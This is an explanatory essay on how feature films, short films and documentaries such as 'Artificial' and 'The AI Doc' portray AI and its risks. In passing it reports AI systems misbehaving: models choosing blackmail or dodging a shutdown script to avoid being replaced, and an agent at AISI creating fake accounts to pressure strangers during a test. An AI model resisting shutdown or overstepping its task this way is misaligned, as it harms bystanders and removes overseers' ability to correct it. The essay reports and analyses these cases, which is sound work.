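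The clarity questionnaire measured whether students felt they understood service robots, not what they knew about them. Students agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", but nobody checked whether they could, or whether real robots could do those chores. No robot on sale in 2012 or 2016 could have done what Frank's does. A film can evidently leave people feeling for at least two weeks that they understand a technology, and they would presumably feel the same if the film had got the technology wrong.

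*Robot and Frank* is also a gentle film with a helpful robot. The researchers concede that a story about dangerous machines might have turned people against them, and the experiment did not test whether a *Terminator* film would make viewers think human extinction more likely. In *I saw it on YouTube*, a study of 160 people, videos of real, advanced robots from the company Boston Dynamics shifted attitudes towards future AI. But the paper describes most of the evidence in the field as either anecdotal or drawn from a few small laboratory experiments.

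### What people can imagine and what they expect

Interviews can't measure the effect of a film, but they can show how people use films when they think aloud. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, 30 before ChatGPT's release (October 2021 to April 2022) and 30 after it (October 2024 to February 2025). None of the students studied a technical subject, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Nearly all the films they discussed were American, which is unsurprising because Hollywood dominates Hungarian cinemas.

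The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, whether or not either was likely. Separately, they asked what the student thought would really happen. Most surveys don't distinguish the futures people can imagine from the ones they expect. A person may picture a robot war in detail and think it absurd, or feel sure that AI will improve the world without being able to picture how.

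That is more or less what the interviewers found. Students readily described bad futures in which society had changed, with uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. One began with a scene "when everything is in flames, and you're running away", and went on to describe a war between humans and robots. Another just said, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film as shorthand like this, expecting the interviewer to fill in the rest. When asked about a good future, most could offer only generalities about better healthcare, or household conveniences such as smarter vacuum cleaners and robots that do the washing-up, in a society mostly like today's.

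Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. They think the shorthand view is correct but incomplete, because a film such as *The Terminator* also gives people a plot, with a turning point and recognisable roles, that they can use to imagine a future of their own. Few films provide a comparable plot for a good future, perhaps because, as one student pointed out, a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama.

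Films seemed to have much less influence on what the students expected. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The rest typically believed it exaggerated real problems. They thought the worst outcomes were 100 to 200 years away, if they were possible at all, and that a moderately pleasant future with helpful machines was more achievable. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom.

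Whether students had seen the films hardly mattered. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt. Eight said that it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it anyway. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People pick up the story of a machine takeover from jokes, pictures and conversation, which is a problem for every survey that compares frequent viewers with everyone else. If *The Terminator* has reached both groups, the survey will find little difference between them even if the film has affected everyone.

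The interviews don't show that films cause the gap. People may find any disaster easier to describe than any paradise, whether or not it involves AI. The researchers could have checked this by asking the same students to describe the best and worst futures of medicine or farming. They also interviewed only a small group of young, educated city-dwellers. Older or less educated people might be more afraid of AI or more likely to take films literally.

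Even so, the gap helps to explain why so many people can worry about AI without being able to say how it would end humanity. The student who imagined everything in flames described a war and a dictatorship but gave no reason for either, at least in the passage that Vicsek and Pinter quote. Films usually leave out the reason too. The researchers share the worry that listeners may dismiss a sound warning because it resembles a film. One student told them, "We should have positive utopias as well", and they propose developing detailed pictures of good futures in public workshops and bringing them to a wider audience, partly by working with people in the media.

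### A missing experiment

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to watch a film about an AI takeover and then measured whether they thought a takeover more likely. That experiment would be fairly easy to run. It would need several hundred people, an equally tense control film, and a follow-up some weeks later. It should include questions about the film's explanation of the danger, for example whether an AI must become conscious before it can threaten anyone. The existing studies mostly measured whether people like robots, support AI or would use it. A viewer could come out of *The Terminator* with the same opinion of AI as before and a new, mistaken idea of what makes it dangerous, and none of these questionnaires would detect the change.

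Even a good experiment of this kind would show only how one more film affects people who already know the usual stories about AI. It couldn't show what the public would believe if Hollywood had never made films about AI, because researchers have no such public to compare with.

### Are chatbots replacing the films?

Most of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and experience with real AI may since have weakened any influence films had. In the first round of interviews in Budapest, AI was still largely speculative for the students, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about it. Some had used nothing more advanced than the voice assistant Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied more on that experience and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first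 round often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but that assumption had largely disappeared by the second.

The two rounds involved different students, and three years of news about AI came between them, so chatbots may not explain the whole change. But surveys show a similar shift. When Brewer and colleagues asked people in March 2020 for their first thought about AI, 29% mentioned robots and 11% mentioned science fiction. In Pew's 2026 survey, the two together came to 8%. Pew asked for a "type" of AI, which encourages people to name a product, but this wording seems unlikely to explain all of such a large drop. Film titles were never very common in these answers, and even in 2020 fewer than 2% of people named the Terminator or Skynet.

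Direct experience may also change attitudes more than second-hand impressions do. *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, by Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott, reports experiments in which meeting a robot changed both the opinions people stated openly and those that showed up only in indirect tests. Indirect contact changed only the opinions that showed up in indirect tests.

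However, while using a chatbot can correct the idea that AI needs a metal body or that a machine can't write a poem, it doesn't teach people what losing control of AI would be like. If fiction has the most influence where people have no other source, films should continue to influence beliefs about AI catastrophe for longer than other beliefs about AI. Some of the students interviewed after ChatGPT's release even thought that its rapid progress had made the films more believable. The last of those interviews took place in February 2025, more than a year before the incident at AISI.

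## Does drama have to sacrifice technical accuracy?

Film-makers can make a drama without getting AI wrong, but drama makes some mistakes much more tempting than others. A feature film usually needs a character who wants something, a conflict people can see, a story that fits in two hours, and an ending. AI research rarely has any of these. Most of it is teams running programs on distant computers, measuring how often something happens, and arguing about what the measurements mean.

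### How a film's needs lead to errors

| What a film usually needs | What AI research is like | Tests most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A character with a motive | A system's aims come out of training, and nobody can read them off | Argument, mechanism |
| A conflict people can see | Numbers change inside a data centre | Mechanism |
| A story that fits into two hours | Large teams work for years | Mechanism, and facts if the events are real |
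| An ending | Experts disagree about how things will turn out | Evidence, argument |

One line of dialogue can establish that a machine hates people. The danger researchers describe takes longer to explain, because viewers have to learn what task the machine has, why it must stay on to finish it, and why people might get in its way. Even a writer who understands the argument may cut this explanation to keep the story moving. The machine then attacks people for no stated reason, and many viewers will assume it hates them.

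Most robots in films about AI are there because drama needs visible conflict, and a robot gives the actors something to run from. When Mythos 5 set up fake accounts to pressure a stranger, a camera in the room would have recorded at most text on a screen.

Compressing the story produces two more of the familiar errors. Films replace months of training with one scene in which a machine wakes up, and a staff of hundreds with a lone genius. Both changes save money as well as time. In fiction, they mislead audiences only about how the technology works, but in a film about real events, they also misrepresent real people.

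Research results are often rates, and a film can't easily show a rate. AISI's agents overstepped in about one run in twelve. A director would naturally film the worst run, so viewers would learn that an agent can behave like this but not that most runs passed without trouble. A character could mention the figure, but people would probably remember the scene better than the number.

Drama's need for an ending is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. If people win, the danger looks manageable, and if they lose, it looks inevitable. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth, so either ending favors one side of that debate. *Ex Machina* partly avoids this problem by stopping with Ava in a city crowd, before showing what she will do there.

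Sometimes the accurate version is also the more dramatic one. Alfred Hitchcock used to explain suspense with a bomb under a table. If it goes off without warning, the audience gets a few seconds of surprise, but if the audience knows about it while the characters chat, even a dull conversation becomes suspenseful. AISI's staff worked for three days without knowing what one of their agents was doing to strangers on the internet. A film could create the same kind of suspense by cutting between the staff and the agent for half an hour, without inventing an escape or a robot.

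### What scientific advisers can change

Studios often hire scientists to advise on films. David Kirby, who trained as a geneticist before studying science in cinema, gives the fullest account of what these advisers do in *Lab Coats in Hollywood* (2011). They make suggestions, and the director decides whether to use them. Kirby finds that directors mainly want science that audiences will find plausible, and value accuracy as far as it helps with that.

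An adviser who joins while the script is still changing can affect the story, but one who arrives after the crew has built the sets can correct only details such as the equations on a whiteboard. Film-makers readily accept advice that is inexpensive to follow or gives them an idea for a scene, and they drop advice that would remove something the plot depends on. Advisers therefore do better by offering a solution to a storytelling problem than by listing mistakes. An awkward side effect of their work is that correct details make the invented parts more convincing too.

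*Ex Machina* fits this account closely. Alex Garland had read *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, a book on consciousness by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, and brought Shanahan in as an adviser. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The film centers on a changed version, in which Nathan shows Caleb that Ava is a robot and asks whether he still thinks she is conscious. Shanahan has since called this "the Garland test" in academic writing. The change improved both the science and the drama, because it asks a better question about consciousness than Turing's and puts the two leads face to face.

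Shanahan's book also appears in the film in a form that almost nobody could notice. The code on Caleb's screen in one scene is a working Python program that prints the book's ISBN when run. Including it cost the production almost nothing. The film kept its least plausible element, one man building a conscious robot in a remote house. Correcting that would have meant adding colleagues, and the plot depends on Caleb having nobody else to ask.

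Stanley Kubrick's advisers on *2001* included Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Neither wrote HAL's story, but it probably helped that Kubrick was talking to people who knew the arguments about where AI might lead as well as the technology.

### *Artificial*, a film about the people

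Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* (2026) tells the story of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, up to and including the five days in November 2023 when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Simon Rich, who used to work on the American comedy programme *Saturday Night Live*, wrote the film. Critics have seen it at festivals, and it opens in American cinemas on Christmas Day.

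Several studios turned down the script for Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, and one insider called it "dull", according to a Puck report cited in Dark Horizons' *More Details On Guadagnino’s “Artificial” Film*. Amazon MGM took the film on, then dropped it in June 2026 when it was nearly finished. Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI four months earlier, according to TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie*. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, states as fact that these business ties were the reason. But TheWrap reported that Amazon denied dropping the film because of its subject and tone, and Netflix and Focus Features, which Amazon doesn't own, also passed on the $40 million film. Neon bought the worldwide distribution rights in late June, according to Screen Daily.

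#### The research

The main character for much of the film is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist for years. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, describes how the film introduces him. In 2003, aged 17, he bursts into the classroom of Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on machine learning. Hinton sends him away, but he returns moments later and draws the gaps in Hinton's research on a board.

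Hinton told the story differently in a 2024 interview. Sutskever knocked on his office door, and Hinton gave him a paper to read about backpropagation, the method for working out which way to adjust each weight. A week later Sutskever returned and said he hadn't understood it. Hinton was disappointed, because the mathematics is simple, but Sutskever had followed the mathematics. He didn't understand why Hinton didn't pass the results to a more sophisticated procedure for choosing the adjustments. Hinton said this question took his field years to think through.

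The scene has some truth in it, since a teenager did walk in and ask Hinton something important. But the film replaces a week of reading with a few moments at a board, which suggests that research consists of flashes of genius. Drama hardly required this change, because Hinton's version already has a setback and a reversal, and the student's question would fit into one line.

Critics disagree about the price at which the two men sell their work to Google in the film. Yorke gives it as $20 million, while ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) gives it as $44 million. The higher figure matches the one in *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's 2021 history of the field, so perhaps one critic misheard. Both reviews describe a deal by two people, but the company had a third partner, Alex Krizhevsky, who wrote the image-recognition program that made it worth buying. If the film leaves him out, as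 the reviews suggest, it has reduced even a team of three to two.

After that, the research becomes less prominent. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* says the science "plays second fiddle to the human drama". Yorke reports that audiences must settle for "broad strokes" on how the team built a usable model, and approves, because the relationships create the tension. Albergotti (2026), in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, points out that the ominous trailer appeared on the same September day that OpenAI announced the solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar reward. Few events in the company's history matter more, but there would have been little to film except pages of mathematics.

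#### The boardroom

*Artificial* makes its most serious claims about real events when it explains what went wrong at OpenAI. Strange (2026), in *Sam Altman Can’t Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for ‘Artificial’*, describes a scene in which Altman's staff beg him to take safety more seriously while he plays Candy Crush on his phone. The scene shows the audience in a few seconds that he isn't interested. The A.V. Club agrees that Guadagnino and Rich portray Altman as having put speed ahead of safety.

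The record does not settle whether the board fired Altman over safety. The board said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications", according to Entrepreneur. OpenAI hired a law firm to review the episode. According to the company's summary of March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire him, said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI paid for the review, and Toner had her own decision to defend. A film can therefore defensibly present the crisis as a fight over safety, but that interpretation is still disputed, and cinema audiences may not realise it.

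Sutskever's role has a similar problem. Bogen describes him as the hero, struggling "almost single-handedly" to stop something dangerous. In reality, four directors voted to fire Altman. Three days later Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part, and he signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, as did about 95% of the company. A lone hero makes the story easier to follow, but a man who helps remove his friend and then joins the revolt against his own decision is a better character. ScreenAnarchy complains that the script gives Sutskever only one trait, intense focus, and turns him into an "abstract idea of personified idealism".

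A film can exaggerate a person's manner and still be right about what the person did. This one plays Elon Musk, another co-founder, as broad comedy. Dellinger's (2026) review round-up in *The Reviews Are In* quotes the Financial Times, which called the performance a ready-made *Saturday Night Live* parody, and Variety, which thought it stopped just short of caricature. But one of the sillier-sounding plot points has a real basis. According to Dark Horizons, the script has Musk try and fail to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that he did favour attaching it to Tesla.

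Hiru News reports that Andrew Garfield, who plays Altman, has never met him and based his portrayal on the script, court transcripts, interviews and research. In PinkNews' *Andrew Garfield ‘really scared’ of backlash to playing Sam Altman* (2026), Garfield calls the part "an interpretation of this person".

#### Whose fault is the danger?

*Artificial* shows the motives and pressures behind AI development, which other films about AI usually leave out. *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* (Ryan, 2026) praises it for making clear what drives OpenAI's leaders and how their choices led to the present situation. The film shows investors, rivals and colleagues who object, so the audience can see how people might go on building something they consider dangerous. That is a large part of the fourth link in the argument, the failure to correct or stop the machines.

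The two middle links, unintended goals and instrumental convergence, seem to get much less attention. ScreenAnarchy says the film's whole case against AI is that the dangers come from the moral failings of its makers. If that were right, a more honest chief executive would remove most of the risk. Researchers who worry about misalignment think even a careful and honest company could build a system with the wrong goals, because nobody yet knows how to check what training has produced. Bogen finds that the film portrays AI as an extension of ambition, pursuing objectives without hesitation or compassion. This nearly describes a misaligned machine, but the film applies it to Altman.

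A stage play about the same crisis trades accuracy for drama in a different way. According to Fortune (2025), it renames OpenAI "MindMesh" and Altman "Seth", and puts a character modelled on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the board. Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, was never an OpenAI director, but this change puts the best-known advocate of the extinction argument in the room where the directors decide what to do. The invented names also show the audience that the play is not a factual record.

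### Two short films that began with an argument

Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute made the eight-minute film *Slaughterbots* (2017) to support a ban on autonomous weapons, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. In the film, a salesman on stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills its target with a few grams of explosive. News reports then show swarms of these drones killing student activists and politicians from one party. At the end, Russell tells the camera that the film shows what happens when people combine and miniaturise existing technologies.

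The film gets a complicated argument across quickly. If a weapon needs no human operator, a few people can launch as many as they can afford, and if it can recognise faces, they can choose whom to kill. But the drones do exactly what their owners tell them, so the film is about misuse, not machines with goals of their own. Misuse is much easier to dramatise, because the villains are people with ordinary motives.

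Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, answered it in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He objected less to the drone than to the story's assumptions about the world. The story works, he wrote, only if governments mass-produce such weapons for killing crowds, nobody develops a defence, and terrorists can obtain them in bulk and coordinate large attacks. He thought all of this unrealistic. Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine that weapons that need no supervision are potentially weapons of mass destruction, and that a treaty could prevent their mass production.

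Events since then have supported both sides. Scharre now looks too confident that nobody would produce small explosive drones in such numbers, since Russia and Ukraine have built millions of them. But both countries have also defended against drones with nets over roads and jamming signals, and the film shows nothing like these defences. *Slaughterbots* therefore depicted the mechanism fairly well but handled the evidence poorly, because viewers could not tell that an informed person might doubt the scenario.

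*Writing Doom* (2024), a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd, presents the harder argument about loss of control. A group of television writers has to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of their next series. They ask why it would hate people and why nobody just turns it off. A newcomer who knows the subject keeps explaining that it wouldn't need to hate anyone, and that something much cleverer than its makers would expect them to try turning it off.

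This is an ingenious answer to the problem of motive. The writers want what every film-maker wants, and the conflict in the room arises because the machine doesn't fit. Shepherd doesn't have to show a superintelligence, so she avoids the robot, the awakening and the glowing eyes, and can film nearly everything around one table. This approach requires a lot of talk, which works for half an hour but would make it hard to hold a Saturday-night audience for two hours.

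It also simplifies the dispute. The characters mostly assume that superintelligence is possible, and they raise the objections people think of when they first hear the idea. None of them raises Thorstad's point that an agent can find power useful without wanting it above everything else. The film won the grand prize in a contest on superintelligence run by the Future of Life Institute. This is fair evidence that the film presents the argument accurately, since people who hold the view recognised their own reasoning in it. But the institute campaigns on the issue, and a sceptic might have judged the film quite differently, so the prize doesn't show that the evidence is sound.

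### What does fiction owe its audience?

The evidence only partly supports the view that film-makers owe the audience accuracy because a film may be the only explanation of AI that many viewers ever see. Many people do get information about AI from entertainment, and a film can leave them feeling that they understand a technology, but researchers have found little sign that science fiction changes what people expect AI to do. Hundreds of millions of people can also now try a chatbot themselves. The duty to be accurate seems strongest where the audience has no other way to check what a film tells them, such as what happened in a private board meeting or why a machine might resist its makers.

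The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin gave the classic statement of the opposite view in 1976, when she wrote that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive". On this view, *Her* is about loneliness and *The Creator* is about persecution, and their technical errors matter no more than the talking pigs in *Animal Farm*. This is a good defence of *Her*, but George Orwell could rely on every reader to know that pigs can't talk. A metaphor is harmless when people can tell which parts of it are made up, and with AI many people can't. Someone who thinks programmers write a chatbot's rules might take Skynet's awakening as a metaphor for the arms race or as a rough description of how computers go wrong, and nothing in the film would help them decide.

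Inaccuracies in *Artificial* are harder to defend as metaphor than those in either of those films, because it uses real names. Its makers can reasonably invent dialogue, as films about real people do. They have less excuse for changing why something happened, because many people will remember the film's explanation of the firing longer than the board's.

A third position, that film-makers should keep the argument accurate and invent whatever else they like, is less strict than the first and stricter than the second. It is the most convincing of the three, because the argument is the part audiences are least able to work out for themselves. It is also practical. HAL refuses to open the door because the mission matters too much, and this explanation doesn't weaken the film or require viewers to know how HAL's circuits work. A screenwriter can add a spaceship or a murderous doll without misleading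 anyone about why researchers worry, as long as the script keeps the machine's task in view and the machine resists people because they threaten that task.

But this position doesn't settle how a film should treat doubt. People who care enough about the argument to get it right have often made up their minds, which weakens both *Slaughterbots* and *Writing Doom*. Other kinds of drama have avoided this problem. In *12 Angry Men* (1957), jurors spend almost the entire film in one room, arguing over whether a teenager killed his father. The audience never finds out whether he did, but the verdict still gives the film an ending. A film about a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model could work the same way, with able people on both sides who have to decide before anyone knows who is right.

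## How accurately do documentaries explain AI research and its risks?

Documentary film-makers don't need to invent a villain and can let real researchers explain the danger, so they avoid most of the errors in feature films. But audiences expect a documentary to be true, and its makers still choose who speaks, edit the answers and decide whether anyone gets to respond. The most prominent documentary to explain the extinction argument is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026). Some well-informed viewers thought it was fair, but one expert who appears in it calls it hype.

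### The interviews in *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for the documentary *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell while Roher and his wife were expecting their first child. Silverstein (2026) reports in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that the team spoke to about 140 people before filming interviews with more than 40. Roher asks many of them whether they would have a child now. In *Movie Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and takes the risk of extinction very seriously, describes the order in which the groups of interviewees appear.

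| Stage | Who speaks | What they tell Roher |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Safety researchers and campaigners, including Jeffrey Ladish, Connor Leahy, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky | Machines much smarter than people could kill everyone |
| Hope | Enthusiasts, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, and Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic | Technology has improved life before and AI will do it again |
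| Present harms | Critics of the industry, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru | AI brings deepfakes, inequality and lost jobs |
| The race | Leahy and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, among others | Companies are competing to build dangerous systems too fast |
| The companies | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Developers should test carefully, and governments should help them coordinate |

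Roher seems about to finish on hopeful pictures of babies, but then asks viewers to press their politicians for an international treaty. He ends up as an "apocaloptimist", someone who accepts that AI could go terribly wrong but thinks people can still prevent it.

### The coffee and the anthill

Instrumental convergence, which feature films usually leave out, comes near the start of the documentary. According to Mowshowitz, Ladish explains that power helps with almost any goal, and that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Ladish adds that an AI wouldn't need to hate people, but might treat them as road builders treat ants in the path of a highway. Ladish has good reason to know the subject, since he runs Palisade Research, the group behind Jeremy Schlatter's experiment on models that dodged a shutdown script.

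The anthill analogy is a good short explanation. It corrects the two most common mistakes about motive, that a machine must hate people or be conscious to harm them, because road builders don't hate ants and it doesn't matter whether the bulldozer is conscious. But it leaves out the researchers' argument that a machine would have a reason to deceive or disable people because they can switch it off. Ants can't stop a road, so the builders have no reason to act against them in advance. The film covers this in the coffee line, but a viewer who remembers only the ants will have only part of the argument.

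Neither image explains why a machine would set out to build a road that nobody had asked for. The film seems to deal less fully with this second link in the argument, unintended goals. Mowshowitz can't remember hearing the word "alignment". Leaving out the word does little harm, since fewer than half of the experts in Field's survey knew the alignment problem even fairly well, but leaving out the idea would matter more. Several interviewees do say early on that developers grow AI models instead of programming them, so an attentive viewer could work out that developers might not get what they wanted.

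A guide for viewers, *The AI Doc: Your Questions Answered* (2026), gives the explanation missing from the film. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a ban on developing AI smarter than people. In its example, developers train an AI to paint a house red, and it does. The AI may have learned to care about red houses, approval, bright colours, or moving its arm in a regular pattern. All of these produce the same red house, and the difference appears only when the AI is somewhere new. The example takes less than a minute to read aloud, and it could have made a good scene for Roher and Tyrell, who use a lot of animation.

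### Two verdicts

Mowshowitz calls the film brilliant. He thinks Roher becomes frightened for simplified versions of the right reasons, and that the worried researchers get to make a strong case. He would have chosen images with less emphasis on weapons and physical destruction, but he thinks an outsider's choices make the film more convincing. In a newsletter, MIRI (2026) called the film "excellent" and put it in the same class as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders. Two MIRI staff members gave interviews for the film, but the institute had no part in its production.

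Bender, a professor of linguistics, reached the opposite conclusion. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call the film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". Doomers expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and boosters expect it to cause a golden age. Muldowney and Bender argue that both views advertise AI, because both make it sound enormously powerful. They accuse Roher of passing on whatever his interviewees imagined without checking any of it.

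People on both sides of the extinction debate praised the film. Mowshowitz lists the online personality Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development, among those who found it balanced. This praise is decent evidence that Roher let the camps that most interested him speak for themselves, but weaker evidence that what they told him was true, which is what Muldowney and Bender dispute.

### Checking the disputed statements

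Muldowney and Bender object first to an interviewee's claim that AI can make images and video "from scratch". They reply that the systems can do this only because companies built them from enormous collections of existing, largely stolen pictures.

Most recent image generators use a method called diffusion. During training, the software adds random noise to a picture, has the model estimate what the noise was, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. It doesn't search a store of photographs or cut them up. Stable Diffusion, a well-known early model, was trained on more than two billion captioned pictures and fitted in a file of about four gigabytes. That is roughly two bytes per picture, enough to store two letters of text.

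The interviewee is right about how the model produces an image, but wrong if the claim is about where the ability comes from. Without the billions of pictures people made, the model would produce only noise. It can also reproduce a few of them almost exactly. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tried to recover 350,000 of the pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, and got near-copies of about a hundred. "From scratch" fails the test of mechanism because an ordinary viewer would never guess from it that the training pictures existed. Muldowney and Bender's correction could mislead in the other direction if a viewer took "built out of" to mean a collage. Whether the companies stole the pictures is a question of law and ethics that knowing how diffusion works doesn't settle.

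In their second example, which reflects worse on the film, a speaker says that language models learn patterns such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, and that in the same way AI can "uncover the patterns of the entire universe and everything in it". The speaker is right that machine learning works on many things besides language, and MIRI's guide cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent half a century working out. No such data exist for many other patterns, and no experiment could establish a claim about everything in the universe. The film-maker could have kept the line and then asked where the data would come from.

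The enthusiasts make some weak claims too. According to Mowshowitz, one argues that the real question is whether humanity can survive without highly capable AI, and mentions an asteroid strike. Astronomers have found nearly all the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, and no known one has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. According to Silverstein, another interviewee promises that AI could help people control the planet's climate completely. Roher doesn't seem to have challenged either claim.

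Some of the frightening material also needs correcting. Silverstein writes that in the film one AI system learned to blackmail a chief executive "because it feared it would be replaced". This resembles a well-known series of tests that Anthropic published in 2025, which also included the cancelled emergency alert. Researchers invented a company and an executive who was having an affair. They gave the model emails about the affair and about a plan to shut the model down, and left it few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Models from several developers often chose blackmail, a real finding about behaviour that supports the third link in the argument. But nobody was in danger, and no one can say that the model was afraid, so a viewer who hears only Silverstein's version would be misled on both points.

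In the film's most alarming line, Harris tells Roher that he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school" (*AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, RogerEbert.com). There is no reason to doubt that they believe this, but people who expect a catastrophe are more likely than others to take a job preventing one, so their opinions are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. The RogerEbert.com critic describes them only as the people who know far more than the rest of us about what could go wrong. *'The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist' Review*, in Nonfics, apparently turns the same remark into an interviewee's own prediction that today's newborns won't reach high school. Within weeks of seeing the film, two professional reviewers had lost some or all of the context that Harris was reporting the views of friends who work on AI risk, and casual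 viewers probably did no better.

"Grown, not programmed" is the most accurate of the memorable phrases. It contradicts the common belief that programmers write a chatbot's rules. But plants mostly grow by themselves, whereas developers choose the training text, decide which answers to reward and pay people to grade them. David Kraemer, a cognitive scientist who discussed the film on a panel at Dartmouth College, worried that people already feel AI has just fallen out of the sky. The phrase may add to that feeling.

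Altman's answer about safety is harder to judge. Roher asks what company heads will do to reduce the danger, and Altman says of a new model, "You study and test it very carefully." He says the company then releases the model gradually and takes the next step if it proves safe. This is a fair description of what companies do. MIRI replies that such tests can't show how a much more capable system would behave in a situation nobody has tried. The incident at AISI in July gives another reason for doubt, because the model attacked strangers during a test, before anyone had to decide whether to release it in that state.

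### Errors of fact and disagreements about the future

The statements about images, the universe and the blackmail concern systems that exist, so anyone with the right knowledge can check them. Muldowney and Bender object that the film mixes up today's products with "imaginary tech" that doomers and boosters expect to arrive. They are right that viewers need to know which is which. A deepfake generator, a chatbot and a hypothetical superintelligence are all called AI, and a film that moves quickly from one to the next can make a fake video look like the first stage of extinction.

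But a forecast isn't a factual error just because its subject doesn't exist yet. When Muldowney and Bender published their review in January 2026, most people would have thought an incident like the one at AISI belonged in fiction, and six months later it happened. The incident shows that calling a risk "imaginary" is a poor reason to dismiss it, though it doesn't show that superintelligence will come or that it would kill anyone. Muldowney and Bender also describe the interviewees as some of the "most unhinged people in this space". If that includes those worried about catastrophe, the description is undeserved, since most of the experts in Field's survey thought catastrophic risks deserved researchers' concern.

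Panellists at Dartmouth made a related charge after a screening in May. According to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), they thought the film amplified hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment, contracts and customers. They may be right, since an investor may take a warning that AI could end the world as a sign that it is worth owning. But the same fear is why MIRI demands an international ban, which would end those companies' main business. If companies profit from a warning, that is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true.

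### The missing sceptic

Roher gave a lot of time to both people who fear AI and people who are hopeful about it. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) criticizes the film for giving both sides equal credence without examining the financial interest of the company heads on the hopeful side. Mowshowitz complains that the hopeful side hardly argues at all. He says its case is that people have always feared new technology and technology has always turned out well.

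He concludes that there are no good arguments that we have nothing to worry about, and that the film lets outsiders see this. That doesn't follow, because Diamandis and Beff Jezos are enthusiasts, the wrong people to ask for the best objection to instrumental convergence. Thorstad's objection would have answered Ladish directly. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the economist Robin Hanson also pointed out, after seeing the film, that better arguments exist. They might even have come up in interviews and been cut.

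Bender could have disputed the first link, because she doubts that these systems are nearly as capable as their makers suggest, but Roher grouped her with the critics of deepfakes and inequality. The film therefore includes people who fear extinction, people who are optimistic, and people who want to discuss other issues, but apparently nobody who examines the argument critically. Giving everyone a similar amount of time doesn't correct this. On the test of evidence, five minutes of a philosopher examining the argument would have helped more than half an hour of optimism.

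Some critics also wanted the film to cover more. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* regrets that Gebru, who connects AI with what she calls techno-fascism, appears only briefly. TheWrap's reviewer wanted more about the artists whose work AI companies have used. But Mowshowitz considers some of the concerns in the section on present harms essentially fake and is glad that Roher doesn't dwell on them. The film runs 104 minutes and has more than 40 interviewees, so each would get about two and a half minutes even if the film left out Roher, his family and his drawings.

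### How many people saw it?

Focus Features opened the film in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026), a page of box-office records, shows that it took $646,020 in its first weekend, or $822 per cinema. At about $12 a ticket, that is around 70 people per cinema over three days. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend. Total takings had reached $1,271,825 by 9 April, which suggests a little over 100,000 tickets sold. The film came out for home viewing on 14 April.

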